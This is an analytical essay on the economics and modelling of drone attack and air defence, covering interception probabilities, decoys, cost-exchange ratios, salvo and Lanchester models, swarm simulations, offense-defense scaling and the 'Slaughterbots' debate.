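The formula treats shots as independent, but they often fail for the same reason. Suppose an interceptor's kill probability is 0.8 on clear nights and 0.4 in fog, and the two are equally common. The average is still 0.6, but with two shots at each of 100 drones, 4 get through on a clear night and 36 on a foggy one. Average leakage rises from 16 to 20, and defenders who planned for 16 are badly short of interceptors in fog.

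Repeated shots also achieve little if the weapon can't hit some of the targets. Suppose 75 of the 100 drones are ordinary Shaheds, which an interceptor destroys 80% of the time, and 25 are jet drones that it can't catch. The average kill probability is again 0.6, but two shots at each drone leave 3 Shaheds and all 25 jets. More shots wouldn't stop the jets, so the defenders need a different weapon for them.

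Shared software can cause the most extreme failures. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn said that if one drone in a linked swarm of 10,000 makes a mistake and passes it on, all of them may make it. He was talking about attacking swarms, but the same could happen to interceptors that share information about targets. If all the interceptors in the example succeeded or failed together, a second shot would add nothing. The defence would stop all 100 drones 60% of the time and none the other 40%.

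### Decoys

Suppose a third of the 100 drones are decoys, roughly the proportion in Russia's mass attacks in early 2026, and the defenders can't tell which. The defenders then fire 40 of their 120 interceptors at decoys. The other 80 destroy 48 of the 67 armed drones, and 19 get through.

If the defenders could recognise every decoy, they could take two shots at each armed drone with only 94 interceptors, and 11 armed drones would get through. That would save 26 interceptors and stop 8 more armed drones.

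The raid with decoys does less harm than a raid of 100 armed drones, 28 of which would have got through. Decoys help attackers because they cost less than armed drones, so attackers can add them to a raid without giving up armed drones. If the attacker keeps all 100 armed drones and adds 50 decoys, the decoys again absorb 40 interceptors, and 52 armed drones get through instead of 28.

| Raid | Interceptors ready | Interceptors spent on decoys | Armed drones that get through |
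|---|---|---|---|
| 100 armed | 140 | 0 | 16 |
| 100 armed | 120 | 0 | 28 |
| 200 armed | 120 | 0 | 128 |
| 67 armed, 33 decoys | 120 | 40 | 19 |
| 100 armed, 50 decoys | 120 | 40 | 52 |
| 133 armed, 67 decoys | 120 | 40 | 85 |

In every row, the defenders are assumed to see the result of each first shot and never to send two interceptors at the same drone by accident, so real results would probably be worse.

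### The cost-exchange ratio

The usual way to compare the two sides' spending is the cost-exchange ratio, the defender's cost of stopping one attacking machine divided by that machine's cost. For a $5,000 interceptor that works 60% of the time against a $35,000 Shahed, the ratio is 0.24, so the defender spends 24 cents for each dollar's worth of drone destroyed.

However, a defender can do well on this measure and still suffer heavy damage. In the raid of 100 armed drones, 120 interceptors costing $600,000 destroy drones worth $2.5 million, a ratio of 0.24. If each of the 28 drones that get through does $1 million of damage, the defender also loses $28 million. When the raid doubles, the same 120 interceptors destroy the same number of drones, so the ratio stays at 0.24, but the damage rises to $128 million.

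Relying on the ratio can even lead a defender to buy the wrong interceptor. A $5,000 model that works 30% of the time costs about $17,000 per kill, while a $20,000 model that works 90% of the time costs about $22,000. The cheaper model has the better ratio, but with 120 interceptors ready against 100 drones, it destroys 36, while the more expensive one destroys about 99. The extra $1.6 million spent on interceptors prevents about $63 million of damage.

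Attackers can miss more often than defenders because each miss loses them only a cheap drone. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that an army can build more than 130 small attack drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. If only one in ten works, the army still gets 13 hits. A defender who fails to stop a drone may lose whatever it was aimed at.

### The value of the target

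Defenders can better decide what to spend on a shot by asking how much damage it is likely to prevent. An interceptor with a 60% chance of preventing $1 million of damage is worth up to $600,000. A $3 million missile may therefore be worth firing at a $35,000 drone that is about to destroy a $10 million radar, provided the defenders won't soon need the missile for something more dangerous.

*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) makes a similar point about cyber defence, where defenders set up decoy computers to waste intruders' time. The same spending can be too much for an asset of little value and too little for one that is worth more to the attacker than its price suggests. A power transformer is a physical example, since its loss may shut down a hospital or a factory worth far more.

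Defenders who know what each drone is heading for can also reduce the damage without destroying any more drones. Suppose 30 of the 100 drones are approaching a power station and the other 70 are approaching empty warehouses. If the 120 interceptors treat all targets alike, about 8 drones reach the power station. If the defenders first take up to three shots at each of those 30, only about 2 reach it. In both cases, 28 of the 100 drones get through. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) judges simulated defences by the damage to three protected zones instead of by the number of drones destroyed.

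### Sensors, crews and replacement

Suppose the radars, vehicles and crews at this site cost $10 million a year. If the site faces 50 raids a year and its crews destroy 72 drones in each, these fixed costs add about $2,800 to each kill, and the cost-exchange ratio rises from 0.24 to 0.32. With only one such raid a year, the fixed costs add about $139,000 to each kill and the ratio is 4.2. A site that is rarely attacked can therefore look very expensive on this measure, although its defences may be the reason the attacker went elsewhere. A fair comparison would also include the cost of the attacker's launch crews and equipment.

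Purchase prices can also understate the cost of equipment that wears out. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines a proposal by Booz Allen, an American contractor, to put 2,000 missile interceptors into orbit for $25 billion. The satellites would last only four or five years, so maintaining the system for twenty years would cost $85–105 billion. Interceptor drones don't need a rocket to launch them into orbit, but their batteries age, and faster targets can make a stockpile obsolete before anyone uses it.

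Assume there are 50 raids a year, each with 100 drones. With all these costs included, the defender spends $600,000 per raid on interceptors and $200,000 on sensors and crews, and avoids $72 million of damage. The attacker spends $3.5 million on drones and still does $28 million of damage. The defence is well worth buying, but the raid is also worth launching unless the attacker runs short of money or drones.

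### Hughes's salvo equation

The military has a standard model for attacks of this kind. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, described battles in which ships fire groups of missiles at each other. For each side, the model gives the losses from one exchange:

*losses* = (*incoming shots* − *shots intercepted*) / *hits needed per loss*

Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of targets. If the site in the example has 20 generators and each takes four hits to disable, it loses seven when 28 drones get through. When 128 get through, it loses all 20, and the attacker wastes 48 drones.

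Defenders can reduce their losses by intercepting more shots or by increasing the number of hits each target can take. Shots that jamming or decoys divert count as intercepted, as CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains. Concrete walls might raise the number of hits each generator can take from four to eight, which would halve the losses in the raid of 100.

The equation works well once the defence is saturated, because the number of interceptions has reached its limit. For smaller raids, it underestimates how many drones get through. If 60 drones attacked a site able to stop 72, the equation would predict that none get through, but firing two shots at each drone, with a kill probability of 0.6 per shot, would let about 10 through.

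Hughes found that these exchanges become unstable when both sides can strike much harder than their ships can withstand. The drone raid has a milder version of this problem, since adding 10% more drones (110 instead of 100) raises the number that get through by more than a third (from 28 to 38). According to Davis, Hughes set out to argue for a navy of fewer, more capable ships but concluded the opposite, because a weaker, dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one by striking effectively first.

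### Lanchester's laws

An older model comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote about combat at the time of the First World War. In his best-known case, everyone on both sides can aim at any enemy and keeps firing until hit. If there are *A* attackers and *B* defenders, each attacker destroys defenders at a rate *a*, and each defender destroys attackers at a rate *b*, then the two forces shrink as follows:

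*dA/dt* = −*bB* and *dB/dt* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, a result called the square law. If 100 machines fight 60 equally good ones to the end, 80 of the 100 survive, because 100² − 60² = 80². Doubling a force makes it four times as strong, since twice as many machines are shooting and the enemy has twice as many to destroy.

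Lanchester's linear law applies when machines fight one to one or fire blindly into an area. In these fights *aA* − *bB* stays constant, so only 40 of the 100 survive, and doubling a force only doubles its strength.

The square law poorly describes interceptors fighting one-way attack drones. A Shahed normally doesn't shoot at interceptors, and an interceptor that rams its target can destroy only one. Doubling the number of interceptors therefore at most doubles the number of kills, which is closer to the linear law. The salvo equation fits best because the drones arrive in a group and the damage depends on how many get through. Davis also treats drones as salvos instead of continuous fire, partly because defenders can intercept them, unlike most shells.

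| Model | Main assumption | Drone combat it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Salvo equation | An attack arrives in one group and the defence can stop a limited number | A massed raid by one-way attack drones |
| Linear law | Machines fight one to one, or fire without aiming | Interceptors that ram separate targets |
| Square law | Every machine can aim at any enemy and fire repeatedly | Armed drones shooting at one another |

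All three models leave out most of what happens in a real battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's equations fit individual historical battles poorly because chance affects them so much. They are more useful for seeing which quantities matter than for predicting a result.

### Eight drones against a destroyer

*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly et al., 2012), a thesis by eight master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, contains one of the more detailed simulations of a small drone raid. In it, eight drones attack an American destroyer at once while the ship is alone near a coast in good weather. Four of the drones home in on radar signals and four are remotely piloted. All fly at 250 km/h, covering the last kilometre in about 14 seconds.

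The students built the model in Excel and ran it 500 times. It divided the approach into three distance bands, and random numbers determined how many drones the ship detected and destroyed in each. The ship had a 40% chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 metres, and further chances of 50% at 500 metres and 60% at 250 metres. Its two Phalanx guns and several smaller guns could fire only at drones it had detected. Each surviving drone had a 90% chance of hitting.

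On average, 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship, and the most common result was four hits. With ten drones, the average was 5.4 hits. Allowing for misses, the guns destroyed about 3.8 drones in the smaller raid and 4 in the larger one, so the defence was close to saturation and nearly all of the extra drones got through.

These numbers are weak evidence of how a real destroyer would perform. The detection and kill probabilities were unclassified placeholders, and the students left out the ship's missiles, jamming and decoys. They assumed that the ship would detect the drones too late to use missiles, and that missiles would endanger civilians nearby. Warrior Maven reports that a US warship later destroyed 14 attacking drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. This shows that four hits out of eight is not a general rule, but it doesn't refute the thesis, since the ship may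 have had more warning and could have used weapons that the students excluded.

The comparisons between defences are more useful. Better guns reduced the number of hits much more than better sensors did, until the guns could destroy almost every drone the ship detected. Early detection is still valuable for interceptor drones, because the students raised the chance of detecting a drone at 1,000 metres, not the distance at which the ship could start looking.

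They also estimated the cost of equipping 62 destroyers for twelve years. The last column below shows the extra cost per ship divided by the extra hits avoided, assuming each ship faces one such raid.

| Defence | Average hits | Total cost | Cost per further hit avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing guns | 3.82 | – | – |
| More Phalanx guns | 2.50 | $816 million | $10 million |
| Also jamming | 1.56 | $1,844 million | $18 million |
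| Also radar decoys | 1.12 | $2,862 million | $37 million |

The cost of avoiding each further hit almost quadruples between the first improvement and the last. Even $37 million may be reasonable to protect a destroyer, but it would be hard to justify for a target worth less.

### Swarm against swarm

More recent simulations let the defending machines fly out to meet the attackers. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 attackers against 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers destroyed every defender and the ship or base behind them. The swarms' behaviour differed only in that the attackers steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at the middle of the attacking swarm and then had to chase it from behind.

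Across many such battles, the number of defenders required rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire cut the number required by about 34%. Lanchester's square law predicts 29%, so it works fairly well here, where both swarms carry weapons and fire repeatedly.

The defenders' range mattered a great deal. Clark and colleagues describe a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy either defenders that fire twice as fast as the attackers but have a third less range, or defenders that match the attackers in both respects. By their formula, the planner needs about 99 of the fast-firing machines or 83 of the longer-ranged ones, so the longer-ranged machine is the better buy if its price is less than about 20% higher. When the defenders' range fell below a critical distance, they in effect faced a swarm 10 to 100 times larger.

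In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) also used 50 attackers, but had a computer choose the best flight paths for the defenders. The defence needed 30 to 37 defenders when their weapons had 10% more range than the attackers' weapons, and 52 to 65 when the attackers had that advantage. The better flight paths probably explain much of why these numbers are lower than the 83 above, though the two models also differ in other ways.

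A third version of their model wrongly gave 21 defenders in both cases because it left destroyed defenders in the simulation, where attackers kept swerving away from them. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding". An army that relied on that version would have bought fewer than half the machines it needed against the better-armed attackers.

Other optimistic results depend on more obvious assumptions. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports that defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers across 5,000 simulated raids in its simpler setting. An attacker counted as intercepted once it came within a set distance of a defender, so the kill probability at that point was effectively 1. With a kill probability of 0.6, two in five first attempts would have failed.

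*Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (2026) tests saturation. The defenders were slower than the attackers but moved into position early. They stopped 84.2% of attackers when there were 1.25 for each defender, and 68.9% when there were 1.75. Each defender therefore caught more than one attacker on average, which a ramming interceptor cannot do. Limited to one attacker each, even perfect interceptors would stop only 80% and 57%, and interceptors with a kill probability of 0.6 would stop 48% and 34%.

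Experiments with real aircraft are far too small to check these predictions. Russia's raids on Ukraine are large enough, but the published totals rarely show how many interceptors were ready on a given night or how many drones each crew had time to attack.

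## Whether growing investment on both sides favours attack or defence

In a long war both sides build more drones and more interceptors. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why the results can change even if the ratio of drones to interceptors stays the same. In some kinds of conflict, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

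### The contest success function

Their starting point is the contest success function, a formula that gives the expected success of an attack from what each side invests:

*E*[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's and *S* the attacker's success. If an attack can only succeed or fail, the function gives its chance of succeeding. If success comes in degrees, it gives the average result, such as the average number of missiles that hit a ship. Investment can mean money or forces.

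Garfinkel and Dafoe allow the balance between attack and defence to vary with the level of spending. A single ratio would assume that it stays the same, so that if $3 million is just enough to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, $6 million must be just enough to beat one who has spent $2 million. At each level of spending, they ask how much the attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given level of success. They also ask how well the attack goes if the ratio is fixed, for example if both sides spend the same. The balance "scales" when the answers change as both sides spend more.

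A wall along half a border, for example, achieves little because attackers can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

### Why the advantage can change sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is a ground invasion. The front has ten points where the attacker might strike. There is a limit to how many soldiers can usefully fight at one point, here 1,000 on each side, and each defender costs the attacker two soldiers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. Their formula then gives these results:

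| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through | Attackers needed for 1,000 to break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | No number is enough |

With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker sends everyone to one point, loses 200 to the 100 defenders there, and gets 800 through. With 2,000 on each side, it attacks two points, loses 400 at each, and gets 1,200 through, although the ratio between the armies is the same. By 5,000 on each side, every point has enough defenders to stop all 1,000 soldiers who can attack it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

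The defender eventually succeeds only because of the limit on crowding. Without that limit, an attacker with an equal army would send its whole army to a single point, and 80% of it would get through no matter how large the two armies grew.

The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both parts of the argument. Allied deception made the German army guard many possible landing places, so the Allies could outnumber it where they landed. But congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were already close to the limit of how many troops they could land there. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible beach more easily.

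They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. On average, the attacker has 1.6 useful flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 if each finds nine.

### When the pattern fails

Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

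- A defender who commits the maximum at one point stops almost everything there.
- With enough investment, the defender can commit the maximum at every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find and use gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

If the first condition isn't met, spending more on the same defence may never be enough. A site with hundreds of interceptors is still exposed to a jet drone that none of them can catch. The second condition fails if new gaps appear faster than the defender can close the old ones, as when programmers add flaws to software faster than anyone finds them.

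The defender also has to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that many firms neglect computer security because they don't expect to be attacked, and tend to spend much more only after a successful attack. The owner of a warehouse or an electricity substation could easily think the same way about drones.

New technology can also change the contest success function itself. Ukraine's interception rate fell between May and October 2026 mainly because Russia switched to faster drones, so the fall is poor evidence about the effect of growing numbers.

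### Missiles and drone swarms

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that growth always favours the attacker when missiles attack a ship that has only missiles to defend it. They use a standard model, which is the leakage formula for a single raid with one addition, the chance *Q* that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it:

*hits* = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

With a kill probability *P* of 0.6 and *Q* at 1, 100 missiles against 200 interceptors score an average of 16 hits, and 200 against 400 score 32. To reverse this trend, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors around the ship, but the interceptors would obstruct or hit each other long before they were that dense.

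This conclusion depends on counting hits rather than the share of missiles that get through, which stays at 16%. An attacker who spends twice as much does twice the damage, so the damage per dollar doesn't change. The number of hits matters more than the share when the target is a single ship, which may survive 16 hits but not 32. The attacker also has an advantage if only the defender grows, because it needs about 155 missiles, not 200, to score 16 hits against 400 interceptors.

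Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that full coverage of a target is easier to imagine with defending drones than with missiles, because the drones could hover around it, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers one after another. They call it "plausible but far from certain" that growing swarms will eventually favour defence. Writing in 2019, they described armed swarms as speculative and considered only the case in which other drones are the main defence.

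Ukraine's interceptors fly out to meet a raid instead of waiting in the air, and most ram their targets and are lost, so they are still closer to cheap missiles than to the defending drones in this argument. Ukraine's experience therefore offers little support for the hope that larger numbers alone will one day favour the defence. To gain that advantage, the defence would probably need reusable machines that can each stop several drones.

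### The coverage problem

Suppose a country has 50 sites worth attacking, and an enemy can send 20 drones at any one of them. If the defender uses two interceptors against each drone, it needs 40 to protect one site. If interceptors cannot move between sites in time, it needs 40 at every site, or 2,000 in all, although a single raid uses only 40.

The defender uses 40 interceptors at $5,000 each, for a total of $200,000. This is much less than the $700,000 the attacker spends on 20 Shaheds at $35,000 each. But the defender's whole stock of interceptors costs $10 million, about 14 times as much as the raid. For every drone the attacker adds, the defender has to buy 100 more interceptors, two for each of the 50 sites.

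The comparison improves for the defender over time because unused interceptors remain available. If the defender replaces the 40 used in each raid, the two sides' total spending is equal after 20 raids, and from then on the attacker has spent more. This calculation leaves out crews and sensors and assumes the interceptors don't become obsolete first.

Early warning and mobile defenders can reduce the number of interceptors needed considerably. Suppose the sites are spread across five regions, with ten in each. The defender stations 10 interceptors at each site and keeps another 30 on trucks in each region, for a total of 650. When a raid approaches, the trucks drive to the threatened site, which then has the 40 it needs.

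How far the trucks can travel to intercept a drone depends on how much warning they get. A Shahed detected 100 km from its target takes 32 minutes to arrive. If the crews need ten minutes to set up and launch, a truck averaging 60 km/h has time to travel about 22 km. A jet drone flying at 550 km/h covers the same 100 km in 11 minutes, so the truck can travel less than 1 km. Faster drones therefore make mobile defences less useful, even if the interceptors are fast enough to catch them.

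Low-flying drones are also hard to detect that far away. Calcara and colleagues explain that the curve of the earth hides low aircraft, so a radar on the ground can detect one flying at 200 metres only within about 80 km. Defenders can get earlier warning by putting radars nearer the border, on high ground or in aircraft. But radar can't show where a drone will end up, because the attacker can turn it towards a different site at the last moment. The attacker can also strike two sites in one region at once, which together would need 80 interceptors but have only 50.

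Ranking the sites by value is another way to save interceptors. Suppose losing any of the ten most valuable sites would cost $50 million, and losing any other would cost $2 million. The defender could station 40 interceptors at each of the ten, for a total of 400, and none elsewhere. The enemy could still destroy a lesser site, but would do far less damage. Protecting the 40 lesser sites in the same way would take another 1,600 interceptors, costing $8 million. If these prevented nearly all the damage, they would pay for themselves after about five raids on the lesser sites, so ranking saves the most when raids are rare.

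| Arrangement | Interceptors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at every site | 2,000 | Nearly all stand idle in any one raid |
| 10 at every site and 30 on trucks in each region | 650 | Trucks may arrive late or face two raids |
| 40 at each of the ten most valuable sites | 400 | The other 40 sites have none |
| 10 at each of the ten most valuable sites and 30 on trucks in each region | 250 | As for the trucks above, and the other sites get at most 30 |

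In the last arrangement, a lesser site that receives 30 interceptors in time would let about 6 of the 20 drones through, compared with 3 if it had 40.

These methods make full coverage much cheaper, but only against raids of a known size. In the invasion example, no more than 1,000 soldiers could attack one point. The airspace around a site and the number of launchers must also limit the size of a drone raid, but probably to far more than 20 drones. If the attacker can send 200 drones to one site as easily as 20, that site needs 400 interceptors. Until attackers reach that limit, growth on both sides brings the defender no closer to full coverage.

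### Large drones against air defences

The most thorough published test of whether drones favour the attacker is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, *International Security*, 2022), which examined large armed drones, those weighing more than 600 kg at take-off. It tested the common claims that drones help attackers get through air defences, strengthen the weaker side, and make close combat unnecessary.

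For each claim, they worked out what would happen in a real war if it were true. For example, if drones favour the attacker, few should be lost over defended territory. Their own theory was that air war since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, because modern weapons can usually destroy whatever they detect. If so, a drone's success should depend on the skill and equipment of both sides.

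They compared these predictions with the fighting in western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Commentators had called all three wars evidence of a drone revolution, so the cases favoured the claims being tested.

In Libya, the government in Tripoli fought the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, and observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019. At first, Haftar's Russian-made air defences, supplied by the United Arab Emirates, halted the government's drone operations. The government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. In November 2019, Turkey sent the government anti-aircraft missiles and powerful jammers. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones and the jammers blinded his radars, so the government's drones could fly again.

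The contest changed again in May 2020, when Haftar's crews switched off their radars and aimed with cameras instead. They shot down several drones, but too late to affect the outcome. Throughout the campaign, both sides still needed infantry and mercenaries to take and hold ground.

Calcara and colleagues concluded that, in all three wars, large drones did not by themselves favour the attacker, close the gap between strong and weak, or replace ground troops. They advised governments to be cautious about rebuilding their armed forces around drones, and suggested that an outside power could help an ally facing drones by sending air defences, jammers and trained crews.

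The Libyan case is persuasive because similar drones did well or badly depending on the air defences they faced. But the evidence comes largely from news reports and other public sources, which the researchers admit may contain errors. Later experience in Ukraine is consistent with their finding. A Ukrainian air force pilot quoted by Lawfare estimated a 90% chance that Russia would shoot down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone.

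### What small drones have changed

Small drones have weakened some of these conclusions. Calcara and colleagues left the smallest drones out of their related study of radar because short range and light loads limited these drones to a local role. The Shahed also falls below the study's weight limit, but it reaches cities far behind the front.

The researchers measured success partly by how many drones were lost. This suits large drones, which are expensive and meant to return, but works poorly for one-way attack drones, which are lost on every flight. In Libya, losing 22 of 24 drones was a disaster for the government. In May 2026, Russia lost more than 90% of the drones it launched at Ukraine, but hundreds still got through.

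Small drones are also much easier for a weaker country to make. Foreigners built, supplied and operated all the drones in the Libyan campaign, and Calcara and colleagues found no sign that the weaker side could replace its losses quickly and cheaply. Ukraine, in contrast, mass-produces its own interceptors. But such an advantage may not last. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, describes how Russia built up its drone arsenal and reduced Ukraine's early lead.

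The contest between hiding and finding continues with small drones. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, says that advances in jamming, air defence and deception are matching improvements in drone autonomy. That may be true over several years, but an attacker can do more damage than this suggests before the defender catches up. Russia's jet drones, for example, kept a clear advantage for months.

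### The front line and the rear

An army needs to concentrate its forces to take or defend an objective, but cheap drones make a concentrated force an easy target. Davis calls this the "mass effect". Soldiers therefore have to spread out, gather briefly to attack, and spread out again.

This is a problem for both sides, but it should be worse for the attacker, who has to leave cover and cross open ground. A defender can stay dispersed and dug in for longer. The fighting in Ukraine fits this explanation. War Room describes Russia as still relying on infantry assaults with heavy losses, in which drones bring only small, local successes. But drones attack trenches too, which reduces the defender's advantage.

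The military analyst Amos Fox is more sceptical. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, he considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they can't take or hold ground, seal borders or protect populations. A drone can't occupy a trench, but it can help the soldiers inside hold it by making the ground in front very dangerous to cross. Interceptors over Kyiv have also given its population some protection.

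Behind the front, the attacker has the advantage because power stations, airfields and ammunition stores mostly stay in place and are too numerous to defend fully. In June 2025 Ukraine secretly launched small drones against air bases across Russia, some of them far from the front, and hit dozens of unprotected aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Hype and Airpower Amnesia* (2025).

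Attacks on the rear can weaken the front. CNAS (2024) found that Russian one-way attack drones used up Ukrainian missiles and revealed where the air defences were. The drones may also have drawn scarce air defences away from the front line. An interceptor crew guarding a power station cannot protect soldiers at the front from reconnaissance drones.

Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* assesses how drones would affect Taiwan's defence against China. It considers cost, each side's territorial goals, how each side uses its forces, and whether each uses its best available strategy. It concludes that drones can help Taiwan by increasing Chinese losses, disrupting supplies and making the result of an invasion harder to predict.

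Geography supports this view. An invasion fleet has little cover at sea, and only so many troops can land on a beach at once, as at Normandy. But Cogan and Panda say the advantage depends on Taiwan buying drones at a reasonable price, continuing to produce them under attack, changing how its forces fight and overcoming Chinese countermeasures. China is also expanding its own drone production quickly, so they describe the balance as changing rather than fixed by geography.

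Most of the drones that would help Taiwan stop a landing are attack drones, aimed at ships and troops. They would do little to stop Chinese drones from hitting the island's ports and power stations. To protect those sites, Taiwan would need interceptors and other air defences, and it would face the coverage problem at every important site.

### The bomber that would always get through

Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning about bombers is a useful test for predictions about drones. His pessimism was reasonable at the time because defenders had little notice of a raid and could not keep fighters in the air over every city.

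Radar gave them that warning during the Battle of Britain in 1940. Fighters could wait on the ground until radar detected a raid and then fly to meet it, so a limited number of aircraft could defend a large area. This helped to stop Germany from winning control of the air by day, but many bombers still got through. When Germany turned to night raids, British fighters at first struggled to find the bombers even with radar. Bombing had killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain by May 1941.

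The advantage has shifted between attack and defence several times since then. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, showing that high altitude no longer protected aircraft. Stealth aircraft later restored some of the attacker's advantage, but Yugoslavia shot one down in 1999. Optimists about defence can be as wrong as Baldwin was. Russia's jet drones showed within months that interceptors had not solved the problem, despite Ukraine's good results with them in May 2026.

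As Baldwin predicted, some bombers reached their targets, but air defence could still defeat a bombing campaign, contrary to what he suggested. Growing investment in drones can also favour either attack or defence, depending on what is being defended. Cheap drones probably help an army to hold a front line, but they make it harder to protect many fixed sites behind it. At a single well-defended site, spending by both sides favours the defence only if its weapons can catch the attacking drones and something limits how many the enemy can send at once.

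## Whether machines can protect people in cities

A military base has a fence, a few valuable buildings, and soldiers who take cover when an alarm sounds. The people of a city live and move across a much larger area, and nobody can keep them all indoors for long. An attacker willing to hit anyone can target any street, so the defender has no single site to reinforce.

The size of cities is a serious obstacle to protecting them. A weapon with a range of 1 km, such as Britain's RapidDestroyer, can cover a circular base 2 km across if it is placed at the centre. A city 20 km across has a hundred times the area, so it needs at least a hundred such weapons. In practice it needs many more, because the areas they cover have to overlap and buildings block the beams.

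Buildings also shorten warning time. A drone that comes round a corner 100 metres away at 100 km/h arrives in less than four seconds. A radar on a tall roof doesn't help much, since it can't see down into most streets.

When defenders hit a drone above a city, the wreckage can fall on people below. On 1 December 2026 a drone, or debris from one, crashed in front of a block of flats in Kyiv, and residents saw the bodies of passers-by, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026). That autumn, debris from another Russian drone set fire to a petrol station in western Ukraine and slightly injured two people, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026). Crews can often intercept a Shahed over farmland before it reaches a city, but not a small drone launched from the suburbs.

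In peacetime, nearly every drone over a city is being used lawfully to take photographs, inspect roofs or deliver parcels, so a system that attacks unknown drones will mostly attack harmless ones.

### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized autonomous drones that identify people by their faces and kill them. In the film, a company executive calls the drones unstoppable and says $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them against members of Congress and student activists.

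Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind its policy on autonomy in weapons, replied a month later in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

- Governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
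- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he said that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because he thought the means of doing so were already too common to control.

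Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts from their reply. They argued that weapons needing no individual supervision are potential weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of them. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production. They said an arms race would make such weapons smaller and cheaper, probably cheaper than an AK-47, and that the Islamic State group's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion might then buy millions. They also recalled that British countermeasures during the Blitz were no more than 1.5% effective even after 40,000 bomber sorties.

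Russell and his co-authors were largely right about mass production. Russia and Ukraine have deployed small drones by the million. But people still pilot most of them, and there is no public evidence that any government has stockpiled autonomous microdrones for killing civilians.

Neither side was quite right about defences. The comparison with the Blitz is now a poor one for larger drones, since Ukraine stops about nine in ten ordinary Shaheds. It was always a little misleading, because a one-way drone faces the defences only once, while bomber crews faced them repeatedly. If 1.5% was the share of bombers lost on each sortie, a crew that flew 30 sorties had a 36% chance of being shot down. Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear, and chicken wire is similar to what Ukraine now hangs over its roads. But he gave too little weight to how quickly attackers would find ways round each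 one, as they did when fibre-optic cables and target lock made jamming less useful.

His confidence about access looks least justified for groups with government backing. Iran supplies the Houthis, and a US warship has destroyed 14 attack drones that they launched. Groups without a sponsor have relied mostly on adapted civilian drones.

Scharre has the better record so far on large terrorist attacks. In early 2018, shortly after 13 homemade drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre (2018) predicted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that there would be more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, but none large enough to justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". No group is known to have killed thousands of people in one drone attack since. That is only moderately reassuring, because a single catastrophe would prove him wrong and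 the software keeps improving.

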